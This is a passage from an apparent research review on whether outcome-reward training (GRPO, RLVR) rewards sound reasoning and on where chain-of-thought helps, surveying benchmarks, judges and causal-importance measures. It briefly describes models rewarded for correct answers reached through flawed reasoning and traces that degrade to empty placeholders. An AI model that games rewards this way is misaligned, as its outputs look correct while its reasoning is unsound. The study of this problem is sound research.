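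In training, the evidence is less direct. VeriGate's step credits gave the small model more detailed feedback than outcome rewards, but when the outcome reward was removed, the model was three points less accurate than with standard GRPO. More detailed feedback is evidently not enough if the grades are unreliable. Unreliable grades are not random, though, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of VeriGate's own small gain depends on correct grades.

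A more decisive experiment would shuffle the "correct" and "incorrect" labels among the steps within each solution, keeping the number of each the same. If a model rewarded on the shuffled labels improved as much as one rewarded on the true labels, the benefit would come from partial credit for better solutions. If it improved less, the difference would measure the value of rewarding the right steps.

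## Training on final answers alone: do correct steps follow?

RLVR checks only the final answer, so it has no step grader for the model to exploit. But its reward can't directly distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. Whether training still makes sound reasoning more common depends on how often such reasoning leads to the right answer, compared with unsound reasoning.

### How GRPO scores an attempt

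GRPO, the method on which VeriGate builds, reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. Here the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a formula turns it into the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose six of eight attempts at the apple question end in 9. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If only two attempts were right, each would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Clipping keeps one round of updates from changing any token's probability too much.

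All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so the faulty working "23 − 20 = 4, 4 + 6 = 9" gets the same +0.58 as the correct working. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, call such attempts flawed positives. They had a language model, Qwen3-32B, check solutions with correct answers from three other models, and it found invalid reasoning in 20% to 40% of those solutions.

The reward can also penalize reasoning that was leading to a right answer. In an experiment in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), two models with 30 billion parameters restarted their own reasoning from 90% of the way through. Some restarts from successful attempts ended in wrong answers, and a substantial share of failed attempts contained reasoning that could have led to a right one. A single reward is therefore a noisy measure of the reasoning before it.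 This noise matters less over many attempts, provided that better reasoning succeeds more often.

### When right answers favour right reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this idea into a theorem. They count reasoning as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. For a given question, let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that incorrect reasoning does. The mean reward is

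μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). In a large group, the average advantages are then

- correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- incorrect reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. Training then makes correct reasoning more likely on average, even though the program never checks the reasoning.

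With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and p = 0.4, the mean reward is 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. The normalized reward averages +0.72 for attempts with correct reasoning and −0.48 for the others. The table keeps p at 0.4 and changes the two success rates.

| α | β | Advantage of correct reasoning | Advantage of incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.72 | −0.48 |
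| 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.16 | −0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.43 | +0.29 |

When α equals β, training favours neither correct nor incorrect reasoning. When β is greater, it favours incorrect reasoning. That could happen if careful derivations often ran out of space before reaching an answer, while shortcuts did not.

The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the assumption that α exceeds β. Wen and colleagues call this assumption logical coherence and justify it by saying they expect pretraining to give a model a strong sense of which answers follow from which arguments. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning. Their other assumption, that the group is large enough for the averages to be stable and contains both right and wrong answers, is needed for the algebra but doesn't affect which kind of reasoning training favors.

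The algebra also holds for any property that divides the attempts in two, not just correctness. Wen and colleagues themselves apply it to length. If long attempts succeed more often than short ones, GRPO favours long attempts, which they suggest is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew during training. By the same argument, GRPO would favour a layout or style that correlated with right answers, even if it did nothing to produce them.

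### Training can also make bad reasoning more successful

The derivation treats α and β as fixed, but training changes them. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as the model loses its lucky associations, but the reward pushes β up. In the worked example, an attempt with incorrect reasoning gets +0.92 if its answer is right and −1.08 if the answer is wrong. Among attempts with incorrect reasoning, training therefore favours those that reach the right answer. The resulting rise in β narrows the gap the theorem depends on.

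Results from Ding and colleagues are compatible with such a rise in β. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers, its accuracy improved steadily, but the share of flawed positives stayed at around 30%. In the worked example, where a third of the right answers follow incorrect reasoning, raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 and changing nothing else would reduce that share to 8%. The share could also have stayed constant for another reason. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives are most common on problems a model rarely solves, so a model that starts to solve harder problems may add new flawed positives as fast as it loses old ones.

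Ding and colleagues also tried treating flawed positives, which are correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, as wrong answers during training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than with ordinary rewards but ended clearly higher. They conclude that flawed solutions help a model that can't yet write sound ones but hold it back later. However, the penalty amounts to a process reward from a stronger model, so the extra information in that model's judgments may explain some of the gain.

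### Counting only the answers with sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues developed their theorem in response to a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Researchers had compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions by Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts at a question is right. The trained models do better with one attempt, but Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that the base models catch up and even overtake them when K is large. Yue and colleagues suggested that the base model already contains every correct line of reasoning, and that RLVR only makes correct reasoning easier to sample.

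Pass@K gives full credit for a lucky guess, and lucky guesses become more likely as K grows. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore defined CoT-Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning.

To estimate either measure, researchers sample more than K attempts and calculate how often a random selection of K would include a success. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, three have the right answer, and one of those three also has sound reasoning. Of the 70 ways to choose four attempts, 65 include a right answer, so Pass@4 is 93%. Only 35 include the sound solution, so CoT-Pass@4 is 50%.

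Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. A smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged three times whether the reasoning in each solution was sound. The base model caught up on Pass@K as K grew. But the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires sound reasoning, at every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model did no better on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

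The judge is meant to exclude solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, as one of the untrained model's solutions did on a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square and that its diagonals crossed at a point on the curve, although the problem places that point at the origin. Its equations then gave 480, the right answer.

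Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and had the judge grade solutions during it. The share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first training steps and kept rising. But on easy training questions, a substantial fraction of solutions still had flaws after 180 training steps, when nearly all the answers were right. On hard questions, accuracy improved faster than the share of right answers that had sound reasoning. Even this evidence, from supporters of outcome reward, shows that models trained with it learn sound reasoning more slowly than they learn to give right answers.

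The conference version of the paper, by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), adds two kinds of evidence that don't need a judge. The first comes from programming, where running the code checks the answer and guessing rarely works. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained by RLVR, had higher Pass@K than its predecessor on most of six versions of a programming benchmark. This supports the claim that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning before the code was correct.

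Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on solutions from different stages of RLVR. Other models learned better from solutions generated after the training, and fine-tuning on these solutions reproduced the trained model's performance on new questions. The researchers take this as proof of better reasoning. Chandra and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest some caution, because rewriting human solutions in a more familiar style also made them better training material, with no intended change to the logic.

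### Does the judge check the steps?

The CoT-Pass@K results depend on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues inspected its verdicts by hand, but they concentrated on problems where the model reached the right answer a few times and the judge rejected every one of those solutions. This check can reveal unfair rejections, but not how many faulty solutions the judge accepted.

In September 2026, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by inserting errors. They took 720 right-answer solutions by two recent Qwen models, from mathematics exams in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They made four faulty copies of each:

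- a copy with one number changed in the middle of the reasoning
- a copy without the last quarter of the reasoning
- a copy with a wrong final answer after intact reasoning
- a copy in which the same wrong answer replaced the right one wherever it appeared

Each of three models judged every version three times using Wen and colleagues' instructions, and its majority verdict counted. The table shows the percentage of solutions each judge did not accept, which is the detection rate for the faulty copies and the false alarm rate for the originals.

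| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.1 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| One number changed | 6.9 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Last quarter deleted | 14.9 | 7.9 | 13.3 |
| Wrong final answer only | 81.9 | 65.7 | 29.4 |
| Wrong answer throughout | 75.4 | 45.8 | 38.2 |

No judge rejected solutions with a changed number more often than it rejected the originals. The two larger judges were much more likely to reject a solution when its final answer was wrong, but the effect was weaker when the same wrong value also appeared throughout the reasoning. Repeating the error makes the mathematics worse but the solution more consistent, so these judges seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted most wrong answers as well. It also gave conflicting verdicts on 22% of the unaltered solutions for which it gave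 three verdicts.

Some of the missed errors may have been trivial. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, and one slip in a solution of perhaps 20,000 tokens can matter much less than mistaking a rhombus for a square. The judges also rejected some solutions. Qwen3.6 accepted only 61.6% of the right-answer solutions by older Qwen2.5 models, compared with 94.8% of those by newer models. CoT-Pass@K and Pass@K still give different results for the older group, which includes Qwen2.5-32B, the untrained model in the original comparison. With 64 attempts, the two measures differed by an average of 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones.

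So the audit does not refute the comparison of the two 32B models, since gross errors in the untrained model's solutions may well explain most of the gap. But the judge's approval is poor evidence that all of the trained model's steps are correct, and a judge that misses small errors could overstate the share of sound reasoning throughout training. A better test for this dispute would insert conceptual errors into the 32B models' solutions while keeping the final answers correct.

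### Does the model need what it writes?

Another approach is to measure how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues introduced two measures of this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance compares the model's confidence in its answer part of the way through the reasoning with its confidence at the end. The researchers cut the trace after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives the answer it gave after the full trace. If the trace has T tokens,

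causal importance = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T).

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probabilities differ. It is zero when they are equal and, with natural logarithms, can't exceed 0.69. A model that is 90% sure of its answer before it writes anything, and stays 90% sure, scores zero. A model that is 10% sure during the first half of the trace and 90% sure during the second scores about 0.18.

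Sufficiency measures whether the trace states enough for someone else to find the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same result and 0 otherwise. For example, "23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6" would pass, but "Subtract the apples used, then add those bought" would fail because a reader would need to get the numbers from the question.

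Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, because a false step can determine a model's answer and lead another model to the same answer. Causal importance is closer to what usefulness means in this dispute, but it also counts cases where the reasoning leads the model to a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises such as small sudokus, matrix operations and geometry. For each task they used GRPO with 20,000 examples and rewarded only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

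The traces often became plans with no working in them. For small sudokus, the model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules, then gave a grid. By the end of training on another number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B was writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions. The larger Qwen2.5-7B did better on sufficiency, which generally rose, but the causal importance of its traces was still close to zero on some tasks.

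To test whether reasoning contributed to the gains, the researchers trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the model trained with reasoning was on average about five points less accurate than the one trained without it. On tasks where at least one score ended higher, it was 18 points more accurate. Outcome rewards can therefore improve accuracy even when the text before the answer contributes nothing to it, as sceptics maintain. But the traces that contributed nothing were mostly those without usable intermediate results, and reasoning helped where traces had them.

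The form of the answer may explain part of the pattern. In at least five of the eight low-scoring tasks that Yu and colleagues studied further, the answer is a grid. A model can work out part of a grid while writing it, as in the mazes.

The same training had a very different effect on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yet a trace that the paper prints from the end of this training is a flawed positive, with concrete but incorrect steps that lead to the correct answer. The question asks for the area between two V-shaped lines, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which happens to have the same area.

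### A few examples, or a different reward

Yu and colleagues then tried to repair the traces on the eight low-scoring tasks. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a small number of traces from o3-mini, a stronger model that they had asked to explain each step as if to a student. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn only the reasoning.

Without these examples, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning, and accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With two or eight examples, causal importance rose to between 0.18 and 0.28. With 64, it reached about 0.4, and sufficiency reached 0.65. With 512, sufficiency rose to 0.75 but causal importance hardly changed. Accuracy in the runs with more examples ended between 50% and 63%.

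This is a large improvement from very little data, which suggests that the model could use written steps on these tasks but seldom did. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on swapped or false traces, so the result doesn't show that the examples had to be correct. The examples may have helped mainly by getting the model to write out intermediate results.

The other repair was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, but accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. This is evidence against the idea that a model answers better whenever it relies more on its steps. A model can rely on bad steps, and the extra reward did not check whether the steps were true. Yu and colleagues observe that the extra reward gives the model no new information about the task, whereas the example traces do.

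### Are these the cases in which the theorem fails?

Yu and colleagues' low-scoring tasks may be cases in which α and β are nearly equal, which would explain why the two papers appear to contradict each other. If a model gives the same answer whatever it writes, correct and incorrect reasoning lead to the right answer equally often on any one question. The advantage of correct reasoning is then zero, so the theorem predicts no pressure towards it. On hard mathematics, where the answer depends more on the working, α should exceed β, and both groups report better reasoning there after training. The maze results also fit this explanation, because valid traces helped those models little and did not become more common under outcome rewards.

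This is an inference. Neither group estimated α and β, and Yu and colleagues did not grade whether the reasoning was correct. Their results also allow a second explanation, in which correct reasoning would help but the model almost never writes any. In the simplest version of the theorem, with a single parameter that controls how often the model reasons correctly, the pressure on that parameter is

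p(1 − p)(α − β)/σ.

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, this is 0.29 when 40% of attempts contain correct reasoning. It falls to 0.0013, more than 200 times weaker, when only one attempt in a thousand contains correct reasoning, and a group of eight attempts will then usually have none to reinforce. This explanation fits the success of a few example traces at least as well as the first explanation does, because examples make full working more common. Examples may also make the model rely more on its working, which would widen the gap between α and β.

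Researchers could distinguish the two explanations using tasks such as matrix operations, where a program can check every intermediate result as well as the answer. They could sample many attempts per question before training, measure p, α and β, and then train the model to see on which tasks valid reasoning becomes more common. If α and β are far apart on the low-scoring tasks before training, the obstacle is that correct reasoning is rare, and a few examples of it should be enough for training to start making it more common. If they are close together, outcome rewards will not favour correct steps, however often the model writes them.

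## Comparisons across tasks: where chain of thought helps and where it does not

Whether training on final answers led models to rely on their working depended heavily on the task. The benefit of written steps also depends heavily on the task when researchers test a finished model with and without them. In 2022, Wei and colleagues expected written steps to help most when the task is hard and requires multi-step reasoning, the model is large, and accuracy without written steps hardly improves as models grow.

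"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports little benefit from written reasoning on school math problems that need only one or two steps, because the largest PaLM model already solved at least 90% of them without it. Written reasoning also added very little on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions such as where someone would go to find people. It helped more on two artificial tasks that can be made longer. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". In the other, a form of the parity problem, it says whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. Models that answered directly failed when the test problems were longer than the examples in the prompt. With written reasoning, accuracy on the longer problems rose with model size, though it stayed below accuracy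 at the original length.

Chain of thought no longer helps only large models. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Those models wrote fluent but illogical steps. By 2024, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.4% on GSM8K with intermediate steps and 18.5% without them. By then, developers had trained small models on a great deal of written reasoning.

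### Average gains by type of task

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) is the most thorough survey of where chain of thought helps. Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers on the same model and dataset, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. On average, written steps raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Average accuracy across these three categories rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. Across all other categories, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count this smaller gain as a success because writing steps uses more computation.

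They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The models were released in 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models were common. In February 2025, Anthropic published scores for a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning switched on and off. The table shows both sets of results as percentages of correct answers.

| Task type | Without | With | Gain | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
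| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 | 14 models, 2023–2024 | Sprague and colleagues |
| Symbolic reasoning and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 | Same | Sprague and colleagues |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 | Same | Sprague and colleagues |
| Soft reasoning (inference from ordinary text) | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 | Same | Sprague and colleagues |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 | Same | Sprague and colleagues |
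| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 23.3 | 61.3 | 38.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Anthropic |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 68.0 | 78.2 | 10.2 | Same | Anthropic |
| Exam questions in many languages | 83.2 | 86.1 | 2.9 | Same | Anthropic |
| Following instructions | 90.8 | 93.2 | 2.4 | Same | Anthropic |

The order is similar in both comparisons, with mathematics first and recall far behind, but their baselines differ. Sprague and colleagues confirmed that direct answers started within the first 60 characters. Claude could still write steps in its visible answer when extended reasoning was off, so Anthropic's figures probably understate the gain over answering immediately.

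The first row also understates the gain. One of its four datasets is GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on it with or without steps, which is no better than guessing. Something probably went wrong in this part of the evaluation, because Anthropic had reported about 59% for one of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the benchmark's Diamond subset. The average gain on the other three datasets, all of them mathematics, was about 37 points.

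Many of the smaller gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Testing 14 models on the 13 datasets in the knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense categories gives 182 comparisons. Only 59 showed a statistically significant benefit from chain of thought after correction for the number of tests, and 26 of those were on two general exams that include mathematics.

Formatting can also produce an apparent gain. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 93.3% with steps. But the answer-extraction program failed to parse 10% of the model's direct responses and none of its responses with steps. If unparsed responses were counted as wrong, these failures account for nearly all of the improvement. Qwen 2 7B, which had the next-largest gain on this dataset, had the same problem.

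Averages can also obscure gains in individual models. On soft reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each improved by about eight points with chain of thought, while the other 12 models averaged one point. Much of the improvement came from MuSR, a set of questions about long stories. In its murder mysteries, the culprit is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity, so a model has to establish several facts about each suspect and combine them. GPT-4o solved 70.8% of these mysteries when answering directly and 87.6% when using chain of thought.

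### Equations in a general exam

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics, so researchers can use it to compare different kinds of question. To predict which questions would benefit from written steps, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and responses. This led them to find that an equals sign in the question or response predicted the benefit just as well.

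For GPT-4o, reasoning steps raised the overall score by 4.2 points. Questions with an equals sign made up 10.3% of the exam but contributed 2.4 of those points. That works out to a gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest.

Questions with an equals sign account for between 10% (Llama 2 7B) and all (Qwen 2 7B) of the total gain, with a median of about 62%. The paper's claim that accuracy on other questions is almost identical with and without steps is therefore too strong for some models. The pattern is clearer on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more calculation, where questions with an equals sign account for about 80% or more of the gain in 13 of the 14 models.

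An equals sign is only a rough marker of mathematical content. It can appear in the model's own reasoning, so the classification depends partly on how the model approached the question. Still, it explains gains in subjects that do not sound mathematical. Business questions on MMLU Pro, for example, often involve sums of money, and Llama 3.1 70B improved on them from 44.0% to 67.8% with chain of thought.

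### Writing a plan and carrying it out

To find out why steps help with calculation, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one problem, Courtney counted 48 people, which overstated the true number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40. They had models write plans as short Python programs for mathematics and as logical formulas for deduction problems. The model then answered immediately, worked through its plan step by step, or passed the plan to an external program that could execute it exactly.

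The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o mini in percent. GSM8K-Hard has the same problems as GSM8K but with larger numbers. ContextHub and FOLIO are logic datasets.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, deduction | ContextHub, abduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 64.0 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Plan, then written steps | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
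| Ordinary chain of thought | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 76.9 | 70.4 |
| Plan, then external solver | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 74.7 | 62.6 |

On GSM8K, writing a plan raised accuracy by 6.5 points, and working through it added a further 52.7. This result bears on whether chain of thought helps through its form or its content. A plan already contains extra tokens, an orderly layout and the quantities in the problem. If any of these were enough, accuracy should have risen sharply once the model had written the plan. Instead, most of the gain came when the model added the intermediate results. The experiment does not show that these results had to be correct, because nobody replaced them with false ones. The pattern also differs on ContextHub's deduction problems, where the plan alone provided most of the gain.

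Results with the external solver are indirect evidence that correct steps improve accuracy. The solver makes no arithmetic or logical errors, and it beat the model's own written steps by 19 points on GSM8K-Hard and by more than 27 points on the deduction problems. The models were evidently losing accuracy by executing steps incorrectly. The solver had no advantage on ordinary GSM8K, where the models calculate reliably. The evidence is indirect because the solver produced the final answer, rather than a model reading correct steps. The solver's plans also came from somewhat different prompts.

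Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a poor but universal substitute for a solver. In their detailed results, solvers beat ordinary chain of thought in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but in none of the four that used FOLIO. A solver needs an executable plan, and a quarter of GPT-4o mini's plans for FOLIO failed to execute, so the researchers replaced these failures with random guesses. With chain of thought, a model can often continue from an imprecise plan.

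An earlier example also shows the difference between planning a solution and executing it. Wei and colleagues tested prompts in which the model wrote only an equation before answering. This helped with one- and two-step problems but not much on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, a ping pong player scores 4 points in 20 minutes and then 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote "4 + 20 × 0.25" and answered 6. Wei and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of turning a complicated question into an equation, and the model did use a number of minutes where it needed a number of points. But the expression equals 9, the right answer, so the model also miscalculated. When it wrote ordinary reasoning steps, it found 5 points for the second period and added the 4 from the first.

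### Asking for steps and training for them

Sprague and colleagues measured how much models gained from being prompted to reason step by step. That gain has shrunk as developers have trained models to reason without being asked. In a 2025 report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School found that asking for steps generally raised average accuracy a little in models without built-in reasoning. It also made their answers more variable and sometimes introduced errors on questions they would otherwise get right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to answer.

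A reasoning model writes steps whether or not the prompt asks for them, so this comparison measures only what the extra instruction adds, not the value of the steps themselves. The Claude figures are more relevant to the dispute because they compare extended reasoning with none, and they still show a large gain in mathematics.

In legal tasks, telling a model to reason in a particular way can also do harm. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark built from 1,389 Chinese insider-trading decisions, with about 43 annotated entries per case. The standard prompt asked for a complete chain of reasoning and a conclusion. A second prompt also prescribed an order that legal experts had drawn from real cases: how the inside information arose, who knew it, the trades, the illegal gains,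 the applicable law and the penalty.

The researchers measured how many of the experts' reasoning entries each response matched. They also had DeepSeek-R1 grade the responses for legal logic. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model | Entries matched, standard | Entries matched, prescribed order | Grade, standard | Grade, prescribed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 89.0 |
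| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8 | 58.6 | 94.8 | 62.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.7 | 55.5 | 93.7 | 59.9 |
| o3-mini | 63.6 | 67.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |

The experts' prescribed order of steps helped GPT-4o and all four models specialised in law, but it lowered both scores for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had learned their own ways of reasoning. Legal experts who read the responses found misapplied provisions and invented analysis. Imposing an order apparently made the content of the steps worse. Models did better when told to devise their own order first than when given the experts' order.

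The benchmark provides less evidence on whether reasoning helps in law at all, because every condition asked for a chain of reasoning and neither score measures whether the verdict was right. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-R1 matched no more of the experts' entries than DeepSeek-V3, but its grade was 15 points higher. DeepSeek-R1 was also the grader, so its grades may be biased towards its own style. Human experts agreed with its grades on 88% of a sample of 380 responses, which limits how much of the difference this bias could explain.

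### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

In some experiments, asking for reasoning made answers worse even when nobody prescribed the steps. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues looked for such cases among tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In one task, the model sees strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and must judge whether new strings follow them too. Others involve recognising faces and learning labels that have exceptions. Models also did worse on these tasks when they reasoned. On the letter strings, the reasoning model o1-preview was 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly.

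In the letter-string task, where no calculation depends on an earlier one, a model that answers directly can weigh many slight similarities between the new string and the examples in parallel. If the model writes out its reasoning, it tends to state a rule and may then follow that rule even if it is wrong. This explanation fits the result but needs its own experiment, such as one that gives the model the true rules in writing. The parallel with human thinking is also imperfect, because Liu and colleagues found other tasks on which verbal reasoning harms people's performance but not models'.

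Zheng and colleagues reported a similar loss in 2025 with 16 models and nine datasets that require finding a pattern in examples. Direct answers were consistently more accurate than answers after a chain of thought. Earlier results were more mixed. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports no overall gain from chain-of-thought prompts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small open model on abstract pattern tasks. With these prompts, all three did worse on a multiple-choice version of one set of puzzles, but GPT-3.5 did better on the same kind of puzzle without options. These models came before large-scale training on reasoning, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems.

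*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's social judgments with people's. Adding "Let's think step by step" often produced no reasoning, or reasoning that came after the rating. When the researchers required reasons before the rating, the correlation with people's answers was 0.15 lower than without a chain of thought. People may give such ratings without deliberating, in which case a reasoned rating could be defensible and still match theirs less well.

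Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that involve understanding real clinical text. Chain-of-thought prompts lowered performance for 86% of the models, though more capable models lost less. Many of these tasks involve finding or classifying information in a record, and a long response gives the model more opportunities to depart from what the record states. A dosage calculation, however, should benefit from intermediate steps, as other arithmetic does.

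The accuracy loss persisted in at least one early reasoning model, o1-preview, and was smaller in more capable models in the clinical study. This is too little evidence to tell whether models released in 2026 still lose accuracy on the same tasks. o1-preview and GPT-4o were also trained differently, so some of the 36-point gap between them may not come from reasoning. A cleaner test would run one current model on the letter strings with reasoning on and off.

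### How well the pattern holds

These results mostly fit the view that steps help when a model must compute an intermediate result and use it again, and help little when it can recall the answer or judge it at once. The theory of fixed-depth networks predicts the same pattern for long enough problems.

Chain of thought does not reliably help with questions that connect several facts. To name the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin, for example, a model must first identify the scientist and then the country. Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of such questions, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 69.0% to 56.3% with chain of thought. The questions may involve too few connections for a model to need to write them down. Results on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions also require several facts, are consistent with this explanation. Claude 3 Haiku improved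 from 65.0% to 73.4%, while the stronger GPT-4o fell from 85.5% to 84.5%.

Logic games from the American law school admission test are an exception of a different kind. They require many steps that depend on earlier ones, but chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 30.0% to 37.8%, where guessing among five options would give 20%. A trace that Sprague and colleagues print suggests why. The problem is to schedule students' reports, and one condition rules out afternoons for Olivia and Robert. Llama 3.1 70B found that a schedule with Robert in the afternoon met the stated conditions, then treated George's absence on Tuesday as a problem, although the conditions only bar him from reporting on other days.

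Errors in intermediate steps accumulate, which limits how much chain of thought can help. If a model gets each of ten dependent steps right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right in only about 35% of attempts, little better than a direct method that succeeds 30% of the time. A small gain from chain of thought can mean that the task doesn't need intermediate steps or that the model can't yet write good ones.

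MuSR's team-allocation stories, in which a model must assign people to jobs according to their skills and how well they work together, show how much the second possibility can matter. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 55.2% when it answered directly and 48.8% when it was only instructed to reason. When the prompt included a worked example, it scored 90.0% with reasoning steps and 54.4% without them. Sprague and colleagues think the example made the complicated last step clearer. The model apparently needed a method, and a survey that used only the bare instruction would have listed this as a task where reasoning lowers accuracy.

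The answer's format also matters, because a model can work through part of the problem while writing a long answer, as with the grids in the 40-task training comparison. This may explain why Sprague and colleagues saw only a mild improvement on BiGGen Bench, where models write long free-form responses. They asked the model to plan first and graded only the response that followed, but that response could itself contain reasoning. Their review of published results also put translation and programming in one "generation" category, so its average doesn't show the effect on each separately.

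These comparisons change whether a model writes steps but not whether the steps are correct, so none of them directly tests whether steps must be correct. A large gain doesn't settle the question, because swapped traces produced a large gain in the mazes but not in the word problems.

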